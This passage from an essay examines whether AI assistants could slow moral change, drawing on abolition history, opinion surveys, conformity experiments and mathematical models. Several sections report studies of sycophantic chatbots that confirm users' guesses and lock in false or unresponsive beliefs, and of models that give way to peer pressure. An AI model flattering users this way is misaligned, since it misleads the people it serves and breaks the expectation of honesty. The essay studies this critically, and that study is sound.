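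Anderson thinks that contention corrects such bias. By this she means practices through which people complain about the rules, demand new ones and disrupt life under the old ones. Her examples include petitions, boycotts, strikes and the resistance of the enslaved, who broke tools, left plantations without a pass and escaped. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no free workers went south and asked to be enslaved. She also thinks that criticism has to have unwelcome consequences for its targets, because powerful people can otherwise insulate themselves from it.

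Anderson holds that moral principles are those that everyone could agree to live by, so a person's resistance to a rule is evidence that the rule fails. An anti-realist can accept this view because it requires no moral facts beyond what people are willing to accept. Disputes also continue after a law changes. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes how freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms on which they would work, and so helped shape what others understood freedom to mean.

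Events in Britain's colonies fit her account. The University of South Wales' *Cardinal Newman* attributes the end of slavery partly to political crises that split the pro-slavery Tories and partly to resistance in the Caribbean, which convinced legislators that slavery could not last. Tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, less than two years before the Slavery Abolition Act.

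If Anderson is right, agreeable assistants threaten only some of the pressure behind moral change, because they could weaken the persuasion that accompanies a disruption but would leave the disruption itself intact. Whatever a chatbot told them, a planter would still have noticed a rebellion, and a grocer would still have noticed that a third of his sugar was unsold. But if the grocer had asked a chatbot whether the boycotters were being unreasonable, and it had taken his side, he could have gone on thinking of them as a nuisance.

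A rival explanation of abolition is that the economy changed. Figueroa and Fouka matched about 12,000 petitions to some 9,000 English parishes and found that parishes petitioned more as their industry grew. Manufacturers had little stake in slavery. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations, compared with 30% of MPs with merchant interests. Manufacturers in Parliament also seem to have had distinctive values, since they spoke more about harm and fairness than other MPs did, both on slavery and on other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that social change comes when a group with reforming values and little to lose gains power, and that its support then makes it easier for others to join.

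This explanation also allows a role for dissenters. Among the prominent men of the time, being a Quaker predicted membership of the society even better than being a manufacturer did. But the Quakers had started the campaign and failed in 1783, so its later success may have depended on the rise of a sympathetic class. An AI assistant that repeated conventional opinion would not stop an economy from enriching new groups with different values.

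Abolition is famous partly because it succeeded, and campaigners tend to study successes. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017), for example, draws lessons from it for the movement against animal farming. But nearly every successful reform had a dissenting minority behind it at some stage, and so did thousands of forgotten causes. To find out how much dissent raises the chance of change, historians would need to compare successes with failures, and with attitudes that changed without a campaign. Abolition shows that a small group can start a major moral change, but not how often small groups do so, or whether this change would have come later without them.

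### Moral entrepreneurs and hidden dissent

Howard Becker, an American sociologist, introduced the term "moral entrepreneur" in *Outsiders* (1963). He argued that a rule arises only when somebody makes an issue of a practice and persuades others to forbid it. He applied the term both to crusaders who create rules and to people, such as the police, who enforce them. The term does not imply praise, and both Clarkson and the Americans who campaigned for Prohibition were crusaders in this sense.

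In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote about "norm entrepreneurs", who try to change informal standards of behaviour as well as laws. He stressed that many people follow a norm they dislike because breaking it alone would damage their reputation. Norm entrepreneurs can reduce that damage by declaring their own view, building a group that others can join and revealing how many people share the complaint. Once enough people have joined, the rest may follow quickly, which Sunstein called a norm cascade.

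The economist Timur Kuran explained why such cascades take people by surprise. According to Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express without social pressure, from their public preference, which they convey to others. Preference falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

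Suppose all ten people in a village privately think a custom is cruel. One will condemn it whatever the others do, the second will once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first person speaks, the second follows, and soon the whole village has condemned the custom. If the second person instead waits for two others, the first speaks and nobody follows. Private opinion is the same in both cases, but in one the village appears to have undergone a moral revolution, and in the other it appears content with the custom except for one dissenter. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part in them.

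A system that learned only from what the quiet villagers said in public would estimate that nine out of ten approved of the custom. Slaveholders made a similar mistake when they assumed that enslaved people were content, even though those people could be whipped for complaining. If an assistant then told a doubtful villager that nearly everyone accepted the custom, it would be right about the preferences people expressed in public, and it would give her another reason to keep quiet.

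Conversations with an AI assistant are more private than conversations with neighbours, so people may admit doubts to it that they would hide from a pollster. The company running the assistant could in principle know more about hidden dissent than anyone else. But each person's doubts would stay in a separate chat, where their neighbours would not learn of them. An assistant could help start a cascade of open dissent by telling people, accurately and without naming anyone, that many others shared their doubts. Doing this on a guess would be reckless, particularly in a country that punishes dissent.

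Preference falsification also makes a moral freeze harder to detect. Surveys record what people are willing to tell an interviewer, so if private views change while public ones stay the same, the answers will look frozen until they suddenly change. Several years of stable answers would therefore be weak evidence of a freeze.

### Changed minds or new generations

In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question. Public attitudes can shift like this because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place, which sociologists call cohort replacement. Dissenters who try to persuade adults can cause only the first kind of change.

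Distinguishing lasting changes of mind from temporary shifts in people's answers requires panel data, in which researchers interview the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) uses General Social Survey data from panels of people interviewed three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Suppose a woman opposes legal abortion after rape at the first interview and supports it at the second. If she has changed her mind, her second answer is a better predictor of her third than her first is. If she has a settled view and wavered or misheard the question, the first two answers predict the third equally well.

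Kiley and Vaisey measured this with a number, φ, which is the second answer's share of the weight when the first two answers are used to predict the third. A φ of 0.5 means that the two count equally, so there is no sign of lasting change, and a φ of 1 means that only the second counts. For most of the 183 attitudes and behaviours they tested, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

When asked about abortion after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answers between the first two interviews. If all of them had been wavering, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people as evidence of lasting change. This is probably a little low, because the total would also be 147 if 37 people had changed their minds for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer. But even 37 people are less than 2% of the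 sample.

About 40% of the survey's items showed no lasting change of mind, and no item showed it in more than 5% of people. Views on gender, race and family were among the most settled. Those who did change were more often under 30, although on some questions, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people changed more.

These low rates add up over time. If a random 1% of people changed their minds every two years, about a fifth would do so at least once in fifty years. The method also removes any shift that moves the whole population in the same direction, so it would miss some of the change if nearly everyone became slightly more tolerant at once.

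Same-sex marriage was an exception to the general stability. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting changes of mind, and the change on marriage was among the clearest. Opinion on legalising marijuana also changed a lot in the same period, but Kiley and Vaisey found that this was mainly because younger cohorts replaced older ones.

Simple arithmetic also suggests that generational replacement cannot fully explain the change in attitudes to gay rights. Figueroa and Fouka cite figures showing that the share of Americans who approved of same-sex relations rose from 20% to 60% between 1990 and 2020. Suppose that half the adult population was replaced in those thirty years, that everyone who died had disapproved and that nobody else changed their mind. Approval among the survivors would then be 40%, and 80% of the new adults would have to approve to bring the total to 60%. Many of those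 who died must have approved, so the required share would be even higher.

Kiley and Vaisey attribute the exception to the prominence of gay rights in those years, when social movements were active and leading politicians were changing their positions. They add that the public can attend to only a few issues at a time, so few attitudes can change this quickly in any period. This suggests that dissenters play a narrower role than Kenward and Sinclair give them. Campaigns may lead adults to reconsider, while much other moral change happens as one generation replaces another.

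Later researchers have questioned how settled adults' attitudes are. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels. It objects that earlier work relied on short panels, whereas studies with longer ones have found changes after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement partly to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much. Few of these researchers doubt that early experience matters a great deal.

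### What one conversation can do

Panel surveys mostly observe ordinary life, in which people rarely discuss prejudice with a stranger at their door. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested the effect of such conversations. A 2014 study in *Science* had reported that a short doorstep conversation could permanently change opinions about gay marriage, but the journal retracted it after its first author admitted to falsifying details. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts how Broockman and Kalla uncovered the problems when they tried to repeat the work.

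Their own experiment was in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. They invited 68,378 registered voters to an online survey presented as unrelated to canvassing, and 1,825 took it. They randomly assigned about half of these respondents to a conversation about transgender people and the rest to one about recycling, and 501 came to the door. The conversation about transgender people lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers asked voters for their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether this helped them understand what transgender people go through.

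In Broockman and Kalla's study, a conversation with a canvasser made voters about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The conversation's effect lasted throughout the three months of follow-up, and it held for both Democrats and Republicans, whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

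The evidence on support for the anti-discrimination law was weaker. The first two follow-up surveys showed no difference between the groups. After the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question, a change they had registered before the third survey, voters who had had the conversation were more supportive by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. An advertisement attacking such laws lowered support in both groups but did not close the gap.

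Only about 3% of the invited voters took the first survey, so participants may have been unusually willing to talk. The three-month follow-up was short compared with the two-year gaps between rounds of the General Social Survey, and the researchers could not tell which part of the conversation changed attitudes. They also warned that attitudes towards transgender people might be easier to change than attitudes towards groups that voters had firmer opinions about.

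Even with these limits, the result shows that adults' attitudes can be stable because little happens to disturb them, not because they cannot change. It also complicates the idea of moral friction, because the canvassers did not scold anyone. They let voters explain themselves and drew on the voters' own experience, which an assistant could do too. But the canvassers went to voters who had not asked for the conversation. An assistant that waits for questions would not have reached the people who would never ask a chatbot about transgender people.

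### Growing up with assistants

If most attitudes settle before adulthood, the AI assistants that matter most for moral change may be those that children use. Kiley and Vaisey could not observe this period because the General Social Survey interviews only adults, and they called for more surveys of children and adolescents. There is no direct historical evidence either, since no earlier generation grew up with assistants. Children have long learned morals from books and television, but they could not ask them about their own lives, such as whether a parent was being unfair.

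Cohort replacement changes a society's moral attitudes only if each generation enters adulthood with different views from the one before. Some of that difference comes from what children hear outside the home, from friends, teachers and social movements. An AI assistant that gave children today's conventional answers could narrow the gap between generations, and children who took their doubts to it might be less likely to discuss them with friends who were forming new views. In families whose views lag behind the consensus, though, the same answers would widen the gap between parents and children. Children's views might then become more alike, and attitudes could change faster between generations at first and more slowly later.

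Any such effect would take a long time to show. A ten-year-old in 2026 will not be old enough for the General Social Survey until 2034. If adult life lasts about sixty years, people who were ten or younger in 2026 will make up only about a sixth of adults by 2044. Results for the whole population could therefore look normal for decades after new groups of young adults had stopped differing from earlier ones. Researchers would do better to compare successive groups of 18-year-olds.

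## Mathematical models and simulations of people and assistants learning from each other

Surveys may take decades to reveal an effect on moral attitudes, but researchers can already write down assumed rules for how people and an assistant influence each other, then calculate or simulate the result. They can use such models to find which assumptions affect the result, though they need other evidence to tell whether those assumptions are true.

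### How a crowd can lock in its first guess

Qiu and colleagues imagine a group of N members, one assistant and N−1 users, all trying to estimate the same number, such as the average July temperature in a town. Each round goes like this:

1. Every member makes a private observation, which is right on average but contains random error.
2. Each user reports an estimate to the assistant and how confident they are in it.
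3. The assistant combines the reports, multiplying each user's confidence by a trust weight, λ1, and broadcasts the result.
4. Each user combines the broadcast with their own observations, multiplying the assistant's confidence by another trust weight, λ2.

A weight of 0 means ignoring the other party, and a weight of 1 means taking its confidence at face value. Combining estimates means averaging them, with more confident estimates counting more.

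In the last step, the users mistakenly treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier reports, so they count the same evidence twice. They then report their inflated confidence to the assistant, which passes it back to everyone.

Suppose there are 101 members, so 100 users, and each user has confidence C. The assistant adds up the discounted reports and gets 100 × λ1 × C. Each user discounts this again, so the original C comes back as 100 × λ1 × λ2 × C. For a group of any size, the echo grows with each round trip if

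(N−1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

When both trust weights are 0.1, the product is exactly 1, the boundary between echoes that fade and echoes that grow. At 0.05 the product is 0.25, so each echo is a quarter as strong as the last. At 0.2 it is 4, and after five round trips the echo is 1,024 times as strong as the original. Five round trips take ten rounds, so each user has made only ten new observations, which have little effect by comparison.

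Qiu and colleagues prove that users are certain to settle on the true number at or below the boundary and have no chance of doing so above it. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for a user's private average, which always approaches the truth, but the proof concerns the combined belief.) They also ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the product. At 0.9 the group found the truth, at 1.0 it moved towards the truth but became overconfident, and at 1.1 every run settled on a false value.

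A value counts as false here if it is not exactly right. With both weights at 0.2, the model's equations give a typical final error of less than a tenth of the error in a single observation, because the early reports pool evidence from 100 people. A user working alone would need more than 100 observations to do as well. The more serious problem is that the group stops responding to evidence. If the town later grew warmer, users would observe higher temperatures, but their estimates would barely change.

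### What the theorem assumes

The theorem treats trust as independent of group size. With a million users, trust weights just above 0.001 in each direction would be enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues concede that people tend to trust larger groups less, since a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends.

The assistant might also average its users' reports instead of adding up their confidence. If the users' weights summed to 1, the product would equal λ2 however many users there were, and lock-in would occur only if users trusted the assistant's beliefs more than their own. Training on human ratings looks more like averaging, because if raters prefer an agreeable answer 60% of the time, a million of them produce about the same gap in reward as a thousand.

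The users in this model never talk to each other, but the general version of the theorem covers any network of trust, and adding trust between users can only bring the group closer to lock-in. Friends who repeat each other's views without noticing where they came from create further loops. In this model, then, lock-in does not come from replacing friends with an assistant, and conversation protects people only if they can recognise their own opinions when others repeat them.

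Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking, and knowledge that an assistant gains independently of its users, could pull the group back towards the truth, but the theorem includes neither.

The economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors use a different model, in which people talk to each other and repeatedly average the views of those they listen to (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*). An AI system trained on everyone's views adds one more view. People belong to a majority or a minority group and listen mostly to their own. Everyone ends up with the same belief even without AI, so the model cannot show that AI makes views alike, but it can show whether AI brings the shared belief closer to the average of everyone's original evidence.

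In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, whether AI improves the result depends on its design. When developers retrain the AI quickly on current beliefs, practically no weighting of the two groups improves the result across a range of plausible societies, but some weightings do when they retrain it slowly. Weighting the training heavily towards the majority always makes the result worse. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, this happens once the majority has more than 80% of the training weight. Favouring the minority helps only when the groups are moderately separated. The best results came from local systems, each covering one topic and learning from the people who knew about it first-hand. In every case, these systems did better than having no AI.

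### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, using a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people and an "authority" they consulted. The topics came from four posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. One post claimed that population decline was great for future generations. Another claimed that people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals because she had not retired after her second cancer diagnosis.

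In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and offered its own, and then each simulated person updated their own opinion. Another model scored every opinion between 0 and 1. On the Ginsburg question, opinions started in two clusters with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale.

The instructions probably caused some of this. They described the authority as an expert and told the simulated people to state an unambiguous opinion in fewer than ten words, without saying that the issue was complex. The authority had to choose one of the opinions already in the group, so it could not introduce a new one. Nobody received new evidence between rounds, and Qiu and colleagues say later simulations should add it.

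Language models may also be poor substitutes for people in these simulations. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired each of 391 people with a model given the same demographic details and personality traits, then compared how their beliefs changed after reading messages from others. The match was mixed, and over several rounds the simulated beliefs drifted away from the human starting point. *PRISM-X* (2026) found a related problem in conversations between users and chatbots. When either a real user or the chatbot sought a closer relationship, the other did the same. Simulated users did not reproduce this loop, and they were more sycophantic than real people from the start. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how readily people agree and miss how people and chatbots influence each other. Partly to avoid relying on simulations, Qiu and colleagues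 also looked for a loss of diversity in records of real ChatGPT conversations.

### Values without a truth to miss

An anti-realist cannot directly apply a theorem about false beliefs to morals, but the feedback loop between users and the assistant does not depend on a shared truth. Suppose each user is trying to work out how much they owe their ageing parents, and the right answer for each is whatever they would accept on reflection. Their private observations are then experiences, such as a month of caring for a sick father, and Qiu and colleagues' equations still apply. With both trust weights at 0.05, about 70% of a user's eventual view rests on their own experience. With both at 0.2, that share falls towards zero, and everyone ends up with the same view, which depends mainly on what the group reported early on.

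Anti-realists have reason to regret this, because people would hold a view that their own lives did not support and further experience could not change. So the theorem's conclusion about unresponsiveness carries over to values, though its conclusion about falsehood does not.

The model also represents moral life poorly because its users receive a steady supply of private evidence whatever anyone else does, but people often learn that they have hurt somebody only because that person tells them. The model would have to treat a sister-in-law's tears as one more random observation. It therefore cannot represent moral friction or show what would happen if an assistant removed it.

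In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind model a population in which every user has a personal assistant that keeps an estimate of the user's values. A user's values shift a little at random and move towards those of their neighbours. Experience pulls them towards whatever values best suit current conditions, while the assistant pulls them towards its estimate, which is always somewhat out of date. The researchers found that an assistant whose pull never varies makes it harder for people to adapt when conditions change, and that a more adaptive assistant reduces this problem. They also describe a "trust trap", in which people use an assistant as long as its values match theirs, so they may keep using it after those shared values no longer suit current conditions.

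Their equations help distinguish a delay from a freeze. Suppose conditions change at a steady pace and all users are alike, so that neighbours make no difference. Users' values will then trail behind conditions by a distance that the assistant multiplies by 1 + a/u, where a is the strength of its pull and u is the fraction of its picture that it updates at each step. If a and u are both 0.1, the distance doubles, and if a stays at 0.1 but u is only 0.02, it is six times as great. Once the distance has settled, values change as fast as they would have without the assistant, but later.

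If the assistant never updates its picture of its users, and pulls on their values as strongly as experience does, those values change at half the speed for as long as the situation lasts. That would be a moral freeze, whereas an assistant that remembers its users but keeps learning about them would only slow the change temporarily.

Like the theorem about July temperatures, this model includes a target, because it assumes that each group has one set of values that best suits its conditions. An anti-realist could accept this if "best" means best for the aims people already have. In the model, experience alone is enough to move people towards the target, even without dissenters, so it cannot test Kenward and Sinclair's fear that machines will crowd dissenters out.

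Some models have no target. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), people's messages to each other pass through an AI system with a fixed bias, and the effect of that bias on their opinions grows as they communicate. AI can also change values in ways its designers would not want. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models an AI that makes people's promises to cooperate credible by limiting what they can do. This gives selfish people a material advantage, so there are fewer and fewer people who would cooperate if others did, until nobody uses the AI.

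### Why agreement feels like evidence

A single user can also get stuck in a belief. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. In their example, a person tells a chatbot about a hunch and asks for more evidence. An impartial chatbot would pick examples from the world at large, but a sycophantic one picks examples that fit the hunch. If the user does not know this, each example looks like new evidence for the hunch.

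For example, suppose a user is trying to discover a rule about sets of three numbers and thinks two rules are equally likely, "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers". Suppose also that under the looser rule, only one set in ten goes up by two. The user guesses the stricter rule, and the chatbot gives an example that fits the guess, 8-10-12. That set is ten times as likely under the stricter rule, so the user's confidence in that rule rises from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. If the looser rule is the true one, an impartial chatbot's first example would have had a 90% chance of ruling out the guess.

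Now suppose half of all users guess the looser rule, and the chatbot also fits its examples to their guess by giving them any even numbers. Nine in ten of them see a set that rules out the stricter rule, and the other one in ten become 91% sure that the stricter rule is correct. Averaged over everyone, belief in the stricter rule is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, individuals become surer but the population as a whole learns nothing.

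They tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds in which to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each round they stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence. The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the chatbot:

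| Version of the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to praise the user | 11.8% | not compared here |
| Told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as the one instructed to confirm their guesses, and its users found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences. However, the difference in how often users of the confirming and contradicting chatbots found the rule could easily have been due to chance. People who saw random sequences also dropped out more often. About 16% of them gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If the dropouts were mostly people who couldn't work out the rule, the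 results would overstate how much random sequences helped.

The experiment had a correct answer and low stakes, and Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that people may hold political and social beliefs too firmly to shift so easily. But many moral views rest partly on factual beliefs, and the analysis applies directly to those. A man who thinks that people on benefits are lazy might ask an assistant about it, receive three true stories of fraud, and become more certain of a factual claim that supports his moral attitude. If his sister thinks the opposite and receives three true stories of hardship, she becomes more certain too. Both views can become entrenched in this way even if there is no moral truth about the matter.

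In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), perfect reasoners sometimes became 99% sure of something false, even when a chatbot told them only true facts and they knew it might be flattering them. The paper concludes that correcting falsehoods or warning people would not fully solve the problem.

### An illustration of how the tipping point could move

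The models of crowds and flattery leave out people who refuse to change their minds, who are central to the worry about dissent. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011) modelled such people in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*. Each member of a network holds opinion A, opinion B or both, and members take turns voicing an opinion to a neighbour. If the neighbour does not hold that opinion, they add it to their own. If they already hold it, both people drop any other opinion. Committed members speak like everyone else but never change their opinion.

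When nobody is committed to opinion B, a group committed to opinion A can quickly convert the whole network if it makes up more than about 10% of the population. But when Xie and colleagues simulated a network of 200 that began with B, and committed 10% of members to each side, B still prevailed after 2,500 steps. When they raised A's committed share to 12.5%, A took over within 250 steps. If more than about 16.2% of people are committed to B, there is no tipping point, and support for A grows only gradually as more people commit to it. An assistant that always voiced the majority's opinion, and that people consulted as often as they talked to each other, would act much like a block of people committed to that opinion.

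A simpler calculation illustrates the possible size of the effect, using made-up figures for how much people hear from an assistant. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) reports a 2018 experiment that found a tipping point of about 25% of a group. Suppose that people abandon a norm once a quarter of the voices they hear on the subject reject it, and that an assistant's voice counts as much as a person's. If the assistant supplies a share s of those voices and always defends the norm, dissenters must make up 0.25/(1 − s) of the population for people to abandon it. If the assistant gives both sides equal time, dissenters must make up (0.25 − s/2)/(1 − s).

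| Share of voices from the assistant | Dissenters needed if it always defends the norm | Dissenters needed if it gives both sides equal time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 28% | 22% |
| 20% | 31% | 19% |
| 40% | 42% | 8% |

An assistant that mentioned dissent as often as people did would leave the figure at 25%. So the effect depends on both how often people ask the assistant and what it says about a disputed norm. An assistant that gave equal time to every fringe opinion would also make bad norms easier to spread.

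The starting figure of 25% is uncertain. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) examines how the tipping of a convention depends on how much people remember, how much they move around and how well connected they are, so the figure is unlikely to hold everywhere. The formula also breaks down at high levels of use. If the assistant supplied more than three-quarters of the voices, the formula would predict that the norm survives even when every person rejects it, but a norm that nobody holds no longer exists.

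## Group experiments on minorities, majorities and AI advice

Real people behave less mechanically than the tipping-point calculations assume. Psychologists have studied since the 1950s how people respond when others disagree with them, and a few researchers have recently replaced those others with AI.

### One ally against a majority

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's best-known experiment, a student sat with six to eight others, and each said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were secretly working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who judged the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that the 123 students tested went along with the group's wrong answers 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

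Some of the students who gave in decided the group must be right. Others suspected it was wrong but went along anyway, and some thought their disagreement was a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Asch's students seem to have felt both what psychologists call informational influence, in which people treat other people's answers as evidence, and normative influence, in which they go along to avoid disapproval.

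Students gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time when one person contradicted them, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, but fifteen opponents had no more effect than three. Unanimity mattered much more than the size of the majority. When one other person in the room answered correctly, students made only a quarter as many errors. Even when the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's, the error rate still fell to 9%.

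In one version, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, after which the students made about as many errors as people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left for an appointment with the dean.

By these figures, an assistant that repeated the majority's view would add little to the pressure on a woman whom three people had already contradicted. It would do more harm if it replaced the one friend who would have agreed with her. A flattering assistant might even act as her ally, although it would not share her risk of embarrassment, as the partners of Asch's students visibly did.

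### How a consistent minority changes minds

The psychologist Serge Moscovici objected that research of this kind explained why groups stay the same but not how they change. In 1969 he, Lage and Naffrechoux reversed Asch's arrangement by showing blue slides to groups of six in which two people, working for the experimenters, called the slides green. According to the handbook chapter *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016), when the pair said "green" every time, the other four said it in 8.42% of their answers, compared with 0.25% in a control group. When the pair said "green" for only two-thirds of the slides, the figure was 1.25%, which was not reliably different from the control group's.

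The 8% effect is small compared with Asch's 37%. But when the experimenters then tested people individually on colours that shaded gradually from blue to green, those who had sat with the consistent pair started calling the colours green sooner. In a 1976 follow-up, people facing a consistent majority answered "green" 40% of the time, but their answers on the later individual test didn't change. A consistent minority got only 10% "green" answers but did shift people's answers on the later test. Moscovici concluded that majorities mostly produce outward compliance, while minorities can change what people privately think, which he called conversion.

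Later work supports only part of this. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reported that a minority could alter the afterimage people saw on a white screen after a slide was removed. But other researchers found the same shift when a majority called the slide green. The shift probably occurred because a strange answer made people look more closely at a slide that did contain some green.

The evidence about opinions is better. In a meta-analysis also called *Minority Influence*, Wood and colleagues (1994) pooled 97 experiments. Minorities had the most effect when people answered out of the minority's sight and the question was related to the minority's argument but not directly about it. For example, someone who hears a campaigner attack fur farming might go on defending it but feel less comfortable about zoos. Minorities had less effect on direct questions, even private ones. According to Butera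 and colleagues, the analysis did not support Moscovici's claim that majorities change only outward behaviour.

An experiment on abortion suggests why dissenters might have this delayed, indirect effect. Personnaz and Guillon had people who supported abortion argue with scripted opponents. Some participants argued alone against three opponents, and others argued in a group of three against one. They later heard a recording of the discussion and described what they had thought and felt. As the discussion went on, the negative thoughts of participants facing one opponent focused more on the arguments, while those of participants facing three focused more on their relations with the others. In a puzzle experiment by Nemeth and Wachtler, people who heard a minority's answers found more correct solutions that nobody had mentioned. Dissent may therefore widen the range of views people consider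 even when they reject the dissenter's own.

A committed minority can also win because people want to match one another. The 25% tipping point comes from an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), in which members of online groups tried to settle on the same name for a picture. Once a group had a convention, people working for the researchers pushed a different name, and it took over when they made up about a quarter of the group. But no player had reason to think one name better than another, and all of them gained by using whatever name was becoming common. Switching names is more like changing how people greet each other than changing whether they think slavery is wrong. Overturning a moral norm might take a larger minority if people believe in it, or a smaller one if many already doubt it in private.

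### What makes a dissenter hard to dismiss

Moscovici thought that a majority examines a dissenter's view only if it cannot easily explain the dissenter away. Gabriel Mugny tested something close to this in 1984 with a task like Asch's. In the ordinary version, a minority changed people's private judgements. When Mugny first told participants that the task involved optical illusions, the minority lost all its influence, presumably because people could attribute its answers to error, while the majority gained private as well as public influence.

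Consistent dissent is harder to explain as a mistake, but dissenters can be consistent without repeating the same answer. In a 1974 experiment by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki, a pair who called bright slides "green" and dim ones "green-blue" persuaded more people than a pair who said "green" every time. Participants thought the pair who varied their answers were more confident and saw colours better. In Mugny's studies of political messages, minorities that declared themselves "absolutely" in favour of something usually won less open agreement than those that said they were "rather" in favour, although the two did about equally well on indirect measures.

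A language model that gives way under pressure would make a poor dissenter by this standard. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) repeatedly asked models a yes-or-no question and told them how many of their peers disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, but GPT-4o-mini changed its answer even when a minority did. Newer models have since replaced both.

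Making visible sacrifices for a view is another sign of conviction. In the review *Minority Influence*, Prislin (2022) describes Moscovici's minorities as invested in their position "even at the price of reprisals". People who put up with ridicule for a view, or give up sugar for it as the British abolitionists did, probably don't hold it for personal gain. Kenward and Sinclair pointed out that an AI assistant can't make such sacrifices.

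What dissenters risk or give up for their view matters partly because it is evidence that they are sincere. In most of these experiments the dissenters were reading from the experimenters' script, but the participants did not know that, so apparent sincerity was enough. A user who knows that an assistant would argue the opposite case on request has less reason to wonder why it holds its view. None of the experiments described here compared a sincere dissenter with one known to be playing a part, so the case for the importance of sincerity rests mainly on Moscovici's theory and on Mill's argument that people should hear opponents who mean what they say.

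### An AI that argues against accepted morals

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Asch's design to moral dilemmas. They randomly divided 165 people into four groups and gave them 18 cases, mostly versions of the trolley problem. In one, a firefighter can save five children only by breaking a window, which will knock another person to his death. Participants rated such actions on a scale from "completely unacceptable" to "absolutely necessary".

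A control group answered without influence. Another group answered on a video call with six people who worked for the researchers. The other two groups heard recordings of a robotic voice that they believed was an AI system. In one group the supposed AI gave only its answer, and in the other it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the 18 cases, the people on the call or the supposed AI took a position that went against accepted norms.

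The AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the six humans did, and the AI that gave none swayed them less. On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the human majority averaged 1.12, the AI with reasons 1.23 and the AI without reasons 1.56. The difference between the human majority and the AI with reasons was not statistically significant (p = .60), but with about 40 people in each group, this does not show that their influence was equal. The standard error implies that the true average for the AI with reasons could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 lower to 0.4 higher than for the human majority, and 0.4 is more than the 0.33 difference between the two AIs.

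The index has more basic problems. Venerina and colleagues say that it measures distance from the control group's answers, but also that the scripted answers opposed the control group's. If both were true, a low score would mean that people had resisted the pressure, and the result would be reversed. The conclusion holds only if the index measured distance from the scripted answers instead. The paper also describes the scripted answers as favouring strict moral rules in one place, and the AI as pushing people towards saving the most lives in another. The researchers compared the three influenced groups with each other but not with the control group, so the analysis does not show how far any group moved.

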